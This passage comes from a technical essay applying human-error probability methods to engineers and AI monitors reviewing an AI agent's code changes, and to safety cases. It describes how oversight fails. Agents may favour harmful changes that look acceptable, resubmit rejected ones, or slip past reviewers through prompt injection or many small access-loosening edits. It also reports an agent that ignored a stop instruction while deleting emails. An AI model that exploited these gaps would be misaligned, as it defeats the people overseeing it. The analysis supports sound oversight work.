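People respond to such volumes by checking less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. An engineer's HEP may therefore change gradually as the agent builds up a good record.

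Some users stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough to make a decision. Nobody knows how many approvals went well, so these counts can't provide an error rate, but they do reveal a gap in the human failure event. An HEP for reviewing a change assumes that a review takes place. If the engineer approves automatically for 5% of the year and has an HEP of 0.02 for the rest, the overall value is

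$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.069$$

which means 2.8 harmful live changes a year instead of 0.8.

More time won't help a reviewer who can't understand the work. An engineer who can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones will approve both at the same rate. If the company expects 95% of proposals to go through, the HEP is about 0.95, far above HEART's value of 0.16 for a complex task, which is meant for a person with the necessary skill. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings.

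Even experts can be close to this position. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where agents analysed films of walking fruit flies. One programming language used there numbers the frames of a film from zero, and another numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the wrong frame, yet the program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

### Measured rates of wrong approval

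Recent experiments have counted how often people approve actions they should have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request is wrong only because of what happened several steps earlier.

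Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each action.

| Study | What the person saw | Unsafe or excessive share | Wrongly approved |
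|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description of the action | 50% | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact details of the action | 50% | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 50% | 39 of 120 (33%) |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 50% | 29 of 120 (24%) |
| Yan | Plain description of each action | 39% | 96 of 238 (40%) |

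The rate with the worst screen was more than twice the rate with the best. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The improvement in the last step, from the full log to the combined consequence, may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. An analyst who assigned one HEP to "approving an agent's action" would ignore the effect of the screen, which was clear among these volunteers.

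The 40% figure in the last row partly depends on who defines a failure. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the group allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many of them may have been glad of it. Only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call lowers the overall rate to 32%.

People who could set their own standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who decided every action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Giving users more control therefore doesn't necessarily lower the HEP.

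None of these rates is an HEP for the server company. Its engineer is a trained specialist whose job is at stake, which would probably lower the error rate, but harmful actions are far rarer at the company than in the experiments, which would probably raise it. Volunteers in the experiments could also be more suspicious than the company could tolerate. With the best screen, they wrongly refused 17 of 120 safe actions (14%). At that rate, the engineer would refuse about 5,700 harmless changes a year. Managers would surely press for fewer refusals, which would make the engineer miss more harmful changes too.

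### Not noticing, misjudging and acting too late

Oversight can fail at different points, and a single HEP hides which one. The engineer may never notice the harmful line, may notice it and think it harmless, or may recognise the danger after the change has already done its damage. If $n$, $m$ and $t$ are the probabilities of these failures, each given that the earlier stages went well, then

$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (1-n)(1-m)(1-t)$$

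With 0.1 for each, the HEP is 0.27. An analyst who estimated only the first would report 0.1.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes failed visibly. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, with high confidence. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Others had such evidence but misread it. More testing time might help the first group, but the second needs to understand the code better.

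*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, which had twelve participants from a technology firm, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices. The denominators include any attempts in which the agent made no mistake, so these fractions aren't miss rates, but they show that having a person involved didn't ensure a correct result. One participant noticed an error and considered it acceptable, so anyone counting failures would have to decide whether to include that case.

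Plausible explanations made misjudgement more likely. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the third study, a redesigned screen helped another twelve people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These effect sizes are imprecise because there were so few participants, but a company shouldn't assume that a reviewer who feels better informed has a lower HEP.

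AI reviewers can also misjudge defects they notice. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that one model approved 28 faulty code changes and correctly named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Someone who counted only approvals would mistake those 16 misjudgements for failures to notice the defect. The researchers didn't determine why the model approved changes after naming the defect, and the result doesn't show how often people do this.

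Timing matters most when a person supervises an agent that is already acting. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and didn't stop when she told it to. She noticed the problem and judged it correctly, so training her to be more attentive would not have helped. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useful only to someone who knows what the agent has done and when to press it.

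*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure. A language model did the classification, so the percentages are less certain than they look. If they are roughly right, a supervisor who reads the evidence has a good chance to intervene, much better than one who waits for an obvious symptom.

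A company can also reduce how often its supervisor faces a dangerous action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of oversight strategies in which the strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. In the server company's event tree, such a strategy would reduce the number of harmful proposals below 40 a year and leave the HEP almost unchanged. An analyst who also lowered the engineer's HEP because of the strategy would count its benefit twice.

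### Faults selected to look acceptable

An HEP is an average over the kinds of fault that a person meets. If $q_k$ is the share of faults of kind $k$ and $m_k$ is the probability of missing that kind, then

$$\text{HEP} = \sum_k q_k\, m_k$$

Suppose the engineer misses 5% of obvious harmful changes and 80% of subtle ones, and that four fifths of harmful changes are obvious. The HEP is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. If obvious changes later make up only 5% of the harmful ones, the HEP rises to 0.76, although the engineer's miss rate for each kind is the same as before.

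In a power plant, the mix of faults that arise doesn't depend on what the crew can see. Hidden faults last longer because people repair the ones they notice, but a pump doesn't start to fail in less visible ways when operators get better at spotting leaks. An analyst can therefore measure an error rate one year and use it the next.

A reviewer's average miss rate across different faults may not hold for an AI agent's work. Training the agent on reviewers' decisions discourages the faults that reviewers reject and leaves the ones they approve, even if nobody intends this. An attacker who wants a harmful change to go live would choose one that looks normal, and so might an agent pursuing a goal that its developers didn't give it. In each case, the reviewer sees more of the faults they tend to miss, so the average moves towards the highest of the individual miss rates.

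Repeated attempts increase the risk even if the mix stays the same. Suppose a rejected change can be resubmitted in a slightly different form, and the engineer has an independent 0.2 chance of approving it each time. After five attempts, the chance that it has gone live is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 0.67. An accident model that counts one opportunity per harmful change would give 0.2.

Planted changes measure the miss rate only for faults that somebody at the company thought of, in the proportions that somebody chose. If the engineer catches all 119, the bound of 0.025 applies only to that mixture. The company would have to repeat the trial whenever it changed the agent. If someone or something were searching for changes that the engineer would approve, even a recent trial would probably give too low a value. The accident model would then need the miss rate for the worst kind of fault, which can't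 be measured if nobody has thought of that kind.

### Gatekeepers and takeovers

Frazer-Nash's report for ONR contains 67 error rates and a set of proposed principles for automated decisions. One of these principles rules out the server company's basic design. Where a computer's decisions control the state of a plant, the user shouldn't have to endorse each decision before it takes effect. The basis for a decision should be clear, and its effect should be easy for the user to reverse. Nuclear safety should never depend on the user reversing a decision within 30 minutes.

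Under a related principle, people should be asked to endorse a decision only when the machine's calculated uncertainty could push the risk past the acceptable limit. The interface must also show whether the machine lacks information or has all of it and still can't decide.

Suppose the company follows this advice, and the agent flags 2,000 of its 40,000 proposals as uncertain, including 30 of the 40 harmful ones. The engineer now has 50 minutes for each review, and one change in 67 is harmful instead of one in 1,000. Both should lower the HEP. But the engineer never sees the other ten harmful changes. Even if the automated test stops nine of them, the remaining one uses up the company's whole allowance for the year. The principle works well when the agent reliably flags the changes it is likely to get wrong, but it offers little protection against a harmful change that the agent does not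 flag.

The thirty-minute rule is also hard to meet. A faulty change to a payment service can cause its damage in one minute. The company can't rely on a person to reverse the change, so it would have to limit what the agent may do or test each change on a copy of the system first.

A safety case needs stronger evidence to claim that people will take over decisions from a failed automated system. It must include a "clear and convincing task-based demonstration" that they don't trust or rely on the system too much. An alarm that announces the failure isn't enough by itself. Frazer-Nash expects users to be reluctant to abandon a system that gives them rich information, as drivers are with satellite navigation, especially when the backup shows them less.

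For such a demonstration, the server company would let engineers work with the agent until they were used to it, then make it fail without warning and count how many took over in time. A test on the first morning would provide little evidence, because the engineers would not yet have learned to trust the agent.

### What a borrowed estimate can still do

If a company leaves the reviewer out of the calculation and treats the risk as dealt with because "an engineer reviews every change", it has in effect used an HEP of 0. If the true value is 0.4, sixteen harmful changes go live each year, while the safety case predicts none. Borrowing THERP's 0.1 would give an HEP that is too low by a factor of four, but it would still predict four harmful changes a year and show that the company exceeds its limit.

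This argument shows only that a borrowed value is better than implicitly assuming an HEP of zero. Assuming an HEP of 1 would be safer still. Borrowing is harmful when it produces a low value, such as the 0.0002 that SPAR-H gave for an engineer with a day to spare, because the figure makes an untested assumption look like a finding.

The methods' lists of factors transfer better than their numbers. Time, complexity, training and the quality of the display all affect the engineer, and Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that improving the display may help a great deal. The lists need additions, such as how often harmful changes occur and how convincing the agent's explanations are. According to Stein, pilots resist automation bias better when their training includes deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them, and people who feel personally accountable make fewer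 errors of both kinds. The planted changes could therefore train the engineer as well as measure the HEP.

Some oversight tasks are much closer to existing data than code review is.

| Oversight task | Closest existing data | Main reason the data may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing "stop" after an unmistakable alarm, with a written procedure | Simple control-room actions | The agent may finish before the person reacts |
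| Taking over after a visible failure | Crews in plant simulators | The supervisor may have little recent practice |
| Comparing output with a known correct answer | THERP's tables for checkers | Trust in the agent, and the rarity of errors |
| Judging whether plausible code is sound | HEART's complex task; inspection of weld images | The reviewer has no correct answer to compare with |
| Watching for rare misconduct | Radar watch-keeping and visual search | The misconduct may be chosen to look normal |

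For the first task, an analyst could reasonably start from Frazer-Nash's range for simple actions, 0.001 to 0.1, if a test shows that the button stops the agent in time. For the comparison task, the analyst could start from THERP's 0.1, with a wide range mostly above that value. The borrowed data don't justify any value below 1 for judging plausible code or watching for misconduct, so a lower value would have to wait until the company has measured its own reviewers.

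## Several overseers and many reviews

A company that chooses one human error probability (HEP) will usually use it more than once, because its engineer reviews many changes and the company may add a second reviewer or an AI monitor. Suppose the server company uses 0.07, which was CREAM's value for the code review and close to the geometric mean of all four methods' values. Nobody has measured this rate, but it is good enough to show what happens when an analyst reuses one value.

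### One value over many changes

If the engineer's misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten harmful changes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{10} \approx 0.52$$

The probability of at least one miss in a year with 40 harmful changes is about 95%. For a 95% chance of no misses in a year, the company would need an HEP of about 0.0013, roughly 55 times lower. A claim that no harmful change will go live is therefore much stronger than a claim about the average rate.

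Misses may also come in clusters. Suppose the agent submits the same harmful change to ten servers, and the engineer either catches all ten or misunderstands the change and misses all ten. The chance of at least one miss is then 7%, but if it happens, all ten harmful changes go live. The expected number of misses is 0.7, the same as if the reviews were independent. Assuming independence here overstates the chance of at least one miss and greatly understates the chance of ten.

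### A second reviewer under THERP's formulas

Suppose a change now goes live only if two engineers approve it, and each has an HEP of 0.07. If they fail independently, the probability that both miss a harmful change is $0.07 \times 0.07 = 0.0049$. With 40 harmful proposals a year, both would miss one about every five years.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails given that the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as one expression. If $k$ is the second person's HEP without any dependence and $a$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1,

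$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = a + (1 - a)\,k$$

One way to read this is that the second reviewer is certain to repeat the failure in a share $a$ of cases and reviews independently in the rest.

| Dependence | $a$ | THERP formula | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss | Harmful live changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $k$ | 0.07 | 0.0049 | 0.2 |
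| Low | 1/20 | $(1+19k)/20$ | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | $(1+6k)/7$ | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.6 |
| High | 1/2 | $(1+k)/2$ | 0.54 | 0.037 | 1.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 2.8 |

The company meets its limit of one a year under moderate dependence but exceeds it under high dependence. It reaches the limit when $a$ is about 0.31. Hiring a better second reviewer has limited benefit, because the conditional probability can't fall below $a$. At high dependence, even a second reviewer with an HEP of 0.001 would miss half of what the first one missed.

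The THERP team at Sandia National Labs considered it "most unusual" for a worker and a checker to be independent, as an analyst assumes when squaring their shared HEP. The team considered complete dependence between two people unusual too, but less so. It says dependence rises when tasks are close in time and space or serve the same function, and when the people have similar status, training and responsibilities. It advises analysts who hesitate between two levels of dependence to choose the higher one.

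Their example of a man checking his own tax return shows how much the kind of error affects dependence. If he adds a column of figures from the top both times, dependence is high. If he adds upwards the second time, dependence is low but not zero, because he can misread the same 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day, his arithmetic is essentially independent of the first attempt, but he will probably read an ambiguous instruction the same way again. Two engineers reading the same code may likewise make independent slips of attention but misinterpret it in the same way.

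According to Yang and Park, the THERP team gave no documented basis for the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 in its formulas, and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. In the earlier Reactor Safety Study, the joint probability at moderate dependence was the geometric mean of the values for zero and complete dependence. For the two engineers, that gives 0.019 instead of 0.014. The THERP team described the newer formulas as somewhat more conservative, but at moderate dependence this is true only for HEPs below about 0.028.

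Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from experiments in which students raised the power of a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the degree of dependence ranges from about 20% to 100%, well above THERP's low level. But for each pair, both actions failed in only one or two of the 12 to 16 runs. The calculation also assumes that, without dependence, the students would have failed the second action only once in 1,000 attempts, although they failed the first actions in 6% to 33% of runs. In one pair, five students failed the first action and one of them also failed the second, which gives a dependence of 20%. If the assumed error probability for the second action were 0.2 instead of 0.001, the estimate would be zero. The study also concerns successive actions by the same person, so it can't show which level suits two reviewers.

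### Influence, shared weakness and shared uncertainty

An analyst can have three different reasons for putting the joint probability above 0.0049, and each calls for a different response.

One failure may cause another. The THERP team describes a technician who calibrates three instruments with test equipment that he has a 0.01 chance of setting up wrongly. If he does, he adjusts the first instrument without suspicion. When the second also seems to need adjusting, he has a 0.9 chance of becoming suspicious. Otherwise, he adjusts both it and the third. All three therefore end up wrong with probability $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, whereas three independent errors, each with probability 0.01, would all occur with probability 0.000001. At the server company, the second engineer might see the first one's approval on the screen and read less carefully. Hiding the approval until both have decided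 would remove this influence.

Two reviewers may also share a weakness without affecting each other at all. Suppose 90% of harmful changes are obvious and each engineer misses 2% of them, while 10% are subtle and each misses 52%. The average is still 0.07. If the engineers are independent within each kind of change, both miss with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.52^2 \approx 0.027$$

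This gives 1.1 harmful live changes a year, more than five times the figure for full independence. Hiding the first approval would not lower this number. The company would need a second reviewer with different skills, or one who tests the code instead of reading it.

The THERP team did not find the distinction between direct influence and common causes very useful, because nearly all human dependence passes through somebody's state of mind. They therefore estimated one overall level of dependence. That is reasonable for getting a number, but it doesn't help the company choose between hiding approvals and hiring a different kind of engineer.

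The remaining reason is the analyst's uncertainty about the rate. When the rate is uncertain, a miss by one reviewer is a sign that it is high for both, as with the engineer and the automated test in the pooling example. Suppose the two engineers are independent, but the company doesn't know whether the HEP is 0.01 or 0.13 and considers both equally likely. The mean is 0.07. The chance that both miss is either 0.0001 or 0.0169, which averages 0.0085, whereas squaring the mean gives 0.0049.

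For a lognormal distribution, whose $\sigma$ follows from the error factor as before, the correction is

$$\text{mean of } h^2 = (\text{mean of } h)^2 \times e^{\sigma^2}$$

With an error factor of 10, $\sigma$ is 1.40 and the multiplier is about 7. A mean HEP of 0.07 then gives a joint probability of 0.035 instead of 0.0049, or 1.4 harmful live changes a year instead of 0.2. More than half of the 0.035 comes from HEPs above 1, which are impossible because an HEP is a probability. Capping those at 1 reduces the result to about 0.019, which is still about four times 0.0049. For an HEP around 0.001, hardly any of the distribution lies above 1, so almost the full factor of seven applies.

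Risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. In a simulation, they handle it by drawing one HEP per run and using it for both reviewers. Drawing a separate HEP for each reviewer would bring back the error. If the company had measured each engineer in a separate trial, the uncertainties in their HEPs would be partly independent and the correction would be smaller. More data on each engineer's HEP would shrink this effect but would not reduce influence or shared weakness.

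For repeated reviews by one engineer, the same uncertainty lowers the chance of at least one miss. If the HEP is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.13, the chance of at least one miss in ten reviews is 42%, compared with 52% for a fixed HEP of 0.07, but a long run of misses is more likely. Multiplying point estimates therefore understates the risk when an accident needs several failures together.

### Floors under joint probabilities

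Nuclear analysts often multiply three or more HEPs in one accident sequence, and the product can become very small. *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with HEPs of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the failures are independent, their joint probability is 1 in 100 million. If the conditional probability is instead 0.5 for the second failure and 0.06 for the third, which match THERP's formulas for high and low dependence, the joint probability is 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 times as high.

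One safeguard is a minimum for the joint probability of all the human failures in a sequence. NRC's guide to good practices suggests that this probability should not fall below about 1 in 100,000 without justification, for much the same reason as the minimum for a single HEP. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, report that later guidance sometimes relaxed the limit to 1 in a million, and that neither value has a particular technical basis. They think NRC may have meant the limit as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, although analysts have often treated it as absolute.

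A floor is useful because software drops sequences with very low probabilities from the results, so a reviewer may never see a sequence whose failures an analyst wrongly treated as independent. The quality of dependence analysis also varies widely between companies. But a blanket floor can count one cause several times. Suppose two sequences follow the same fault and share two of their three human failures, and the analyst raises both to a floor of 1 in 100,000. The model adds them to get 2 in 100,000. If the floor represents one operator's heart attack, which would defeat both responses, the total should be 1 in 100,000. A floor can also give the same value to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five, which distorts the ranking the plant uses to plan training.

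Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the floor out of the main model and adding it in a separate calculation. If the result stays within the acceptance limit, the analyst records that and stops. Otherwise, the analyst identifies the sequences responsible and explains in detail how the crew would respond and what could prevent them from succeeding. Grobbelaar and colleagues consider a floor necessary only where nobody has analysed dependence in detail.

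A floor is a poor substitute for that analysis. In the example with three failures, a minimum of 1 in 100,000 would still have been thirty times too low. It would help the server company even less, because with an HEP of 0.07 and assumed independence, the joint probability doesn't fall below 1 in 100,000 until the company adds a fifth reviewer.

### EPRI's separate event for a shared failure

Dependence is laborious to analyse in large risk models. Grobbelaar and colleagues found 24,331 combinations of human failures in a model with 160 individual failures. In November 2025 EPRI published the final version of a method called Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms, which includes the lowest-value rule for selecting an HEP described earlier. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the method in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*.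 The analyst groups actions that serve the same purpose, writes down how one mistake could defeat them all, and adds that shared failure to the fault tree as its own event. This replaces adjusting each combination after solving the model. Another single event covers unidentified causes and serves the same purpose as the floor. Because this same event appears beside nearly every action, the software counts it only once.

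For two engineers with the same HEP, let $d$ be the probability of the shared failure and $r$ the probability that one engineer fails for some other reason. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = d + (1 - d)\,r^2$$

Suppose the agent's misleading description fools both engineers in 2% of cases, and each independently misses another 5%. Each engineer's total probability of a miss is about 0.07, and both miss with probability 0.022, which gives 0.9 harmful live changes a year. A third engineer would reduce this only to 0.8. Rewriting the tool so that engineers see the code before the description could reduce it far more. The analyst can see this because the model represents the shared cause separately.

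The lowest-value rule would be stricter. If both engineers could fail through the same misunderstanding, and each has a 0.07 probability of doing so, the rule assigns 0.07 to the shared event. The safety case would then take no credit for the second engineer.

EPRI's worked example shows that the values can still depend heavily on judgement. In it, seven actions protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, with cognitive error probabilities from 0.00014 to 0.027. Because these differ by more than a factor of ten, the lowest-value rule doesn't automatically apply. The analysts looked for a shared instrument, cue or procedural step, found none, and judged the probability of a shared error negligible. The method then requires them to include the possibility that the crew is busy with the wrong problem, for which it recommends a value of 0.0005 when less than an hour is available and 0.00005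 when there is more time. Thornsbury and colleagues derive both values from EPRI's 2010 guidance on minimum values, so both have the same weak basis as that guidance.

*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* (Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues, 2026) compares the new method with the older THERP-based calculation for the same seven actions. The older calculation gives joint probabilities from 0.000465 to 0.017, depending on which actions occur together. The new method gives 0.0005 for every combination, up to about 35 times lower. A 2026 peer review found no fundamental flaw but made eleven findings and asked for better documentation of the technical basis. EPRI was still resolving the findings in July 2026.

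### A person paired with an AI monitor

The second overseer may be an AI system that reads every change and warns the engineer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes judging such a system by the joint reliability of the person and the AI. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify laboratory hazards. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour calculates that if a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, only 6% of hazards get past both. If the person is tired and misses half, 15% get past both.

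Joint reliability is the right measure if harm requires both the person and the AI to fail. But Radpour gets 6% by multiplying their miss rates, which assumes their misses are independent. With the same individual rates, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0, if the AI catches everything the person misses, to 20%, if it catches none of it.

Radpour expects human and model errors to be only weakly correlated, because a language model doesn't get tired or become used to small violations. This is plausible for lapses of attention but less convincing for misjudgements, since a subtle flaw may be hard for both to detect, and the same misleading description may lead both to the wrong answer. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to a wrong AI, and calls this the most dangerous case.

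Radpour cites a medical study in which AI support reduced doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the AI had missed 30% of cases independently of the doctors, and they had accepted every correct suggestion, the rate would have fallen to 6.6%. Radpour doesn't give the AI's own error rate, so this evidence doesn't show whether the remaining 12% reflects correlated errors, ignored advice or an AI that missed more than 30% of cases.

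At the server company, an engineer with an HEP of 0.07 and an independent monitor that misses 30% of harmful changes would together miss 2.1% of them, or 0.84 a year. This leaves little room for correlation, because the company exceeds its limit if the monitor misses more than 36% of the changes that the engineer misses.

The engineer also has to act on the warnings. If the monitor flagged 5% of harmless changes, it would produce about 2,000 false warnings a year and at most 28 correct ones. If the engineer then dismissed a quarter of the correct warnings about changes they had missed, the expected number of harmful changes that get through would rise from 0.84 to 1.3 a year.

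To test for shared weaknesses, the company could plant 200 harmful changes and have the engineer and the monitor judge each one separately. An invented result might be:

| | Monitor catches | Monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer catches | 135 | 51 |
| Engineer misses | 5 | 9 |

The engineer misses 14 of the 200 planted changes (7%) and the monitor misses 60 (30%), matching the assumed rates. If their misses were independent, both would miss about four of the same changes, but they both miss nine. Independent misses would overlap at least this much less than 1% of the time. The result implies 1.8 harmful live changes a year. The monitor misses nine of the 14 changes that the engineer misses (64%), with a 95% interval from 35% to 87%. The interval is wide because it is based on those 14 changes, not all 200.

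The company can't tell from separate judgements whether the monitor changes how the engineer works. To find out, it could give the same changes to comparable engineers who have used the monitor for several weeks, and count how many they miss among the 60 on which it gives no warning. Engineers without the monitor missed nine of these. If those with it missed 24, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety, the engineer and monitor together would miss at least 12% of all the planted changes, compared with 7% for an engineer working alone.

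## What a safety case can claim from a single value

Suppose the server company settles on 0.07 for its engineer and keeps its automated test, which misses one harmful change in ten. It calculates

$$40 \text{ per year} \times 0.07 \times 0.1 = 0.28 \text{ per year}$$

This is below the limit of one, so the company writes in its safety case that review and testing keep the agent within the limit. That claim depends on five premises:

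1. The human failure event describes the failure that matters.
2. The probability of that failure, in this deployment, is no higher than the stated value.
3. The calculation from that probability to harm is right.
4. The result meets a stated target.
5. Conditions will stay the same for as long as the company relies on the claim.

Combining estimates from several methods bears only on the second premise, and only partly supports it.

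### What each premise needs

To support the first premise, an analyst has to look for harm that could occur without the failure event. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied what AI developers have published about controlling their own coding agents. In those descriptions, code review checks each change separately, and nobody is assigned to track the combined effect. At the server company, an agent could loosen access rights slightly in each of fifty changes, and an engineer with an HEP of zero would approve them all because each is acceptable by itself.

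The second premise needs an upper bound, but 0.07 is a central estimate. When the four methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile of the pooled estimate was 0.42, which gives 1.7 harmful live changes a year even with the test. A count of how often this company's engineers miss harmful changes would be better evidence.

The third premise requires the company to show that the engineer and the test don't tend to miss the same changes. If the test misses half of what the engineer misses, the rate is 1.4 a year. The estimate of 40 harmful changes a year is also uncertain, because it is scaled up from ten in a trial year with a quarter as many proposals. That count is compatible with about 19 to 74 a year at full use.

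For the fourth premise, the company has a limit of "one a year", which could mean two things. If it limits the average, 0.28 is well below it. If it means that no year may have more than one harmful live change, the company has about a 3% chance of breaking it each year. Somebody also has to justify the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat tolerable risk as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. The customers whose payments would fail may not agree with the company's limit.

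The fifth premise needs evidence for as long as the agent is in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to deploy. In established practice, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. The server company would need a list of changes that invalidate its HEP, such as a new agent or a larger workload, and a plan for measuring the engineer again.

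Even an improvement in the agent can invalidate the value. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, that better automation probably makes the supervising driver less ready to take over. If the number of harmful proposals fell from 40 to 10 a year while the HEP rose from 0.07 to 0.28, the company would be no safer. A fall in the number of rejected changes wouldn't show whether safety had improved, because it could result from either a better agent or a less attentive engineer.

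### Confidence in the argument

The company's confidence that its argument is sound is a different quantity from the HEP. Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to state both how safe the system is and how sure its assessors are of that judgment.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference between a prediction and confidence in it with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such predictions have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster's method is.

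Low confidence limits what the company can claim from a low HEP. Suppose it is 90% confident that the HEP is at most 0.07, and knows nothing about the HEP if the argument is wrong. In the worst case the HEP is then 1, so the expected value could be as high as

$$0.9 \times 0.07 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.163$$

A company that claims a human error probability of 0.001 with 95% confidence can guarantee only that the expected value is no higher than about 0.05. Calculating the 0.001 more precisely would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the 0.05 comes from the 5% doubt about the argument.

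High confidence is hard to reach when an argument has many parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging such cases. The fragment had seven components that all had to hold, so an assessor would have to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They got this figure both by multiplying the confidences and by adding up the doubts.

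The server company's five premises would each need about 99% confidence. At 90% each, multiplying them gives 59% for the whole argument, assuming the doubts are independent. Adding the five 10% doubts leaves 50%, which is the worst case whether or not they are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect that confidence might be easier to reach where several different arguments support the same claim.

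Barrett and colleagues tried to make the component probabilities less subjective by using language models as the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured procedure for collecting expert judgements. Other people can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. But models with similar training could all make the same mistake, so repeatable answers may still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, although trying to do so helped improve the safety case.

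Graydon and Holloway (2016) are more sceptical. Their NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques, most of which rely on Bayesian networks or on a theory that separates disbelief from lack of evidence. The inventors had usually offered one worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to look for implausible results, and found them for nine of the twelve techniques. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice.

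One of the techniques takes weighted averages of confidence, which can be misleading. If the company is 99% confident in four of its premises and discovers that the fifth is false, the average confidence is still 79%, even though the argument no longer holds.

HRA is weakly tested, but studies such as Kirwan's have compared its predictions with recorded error rates. Confidence scoring has been tested less. Rather than multiply a doubtful HEP by a confidence score, a company would do better to keep the HEP in the argument, where an assessor can challenge it, and write down the main doubts separately.

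### Oversight in DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one.

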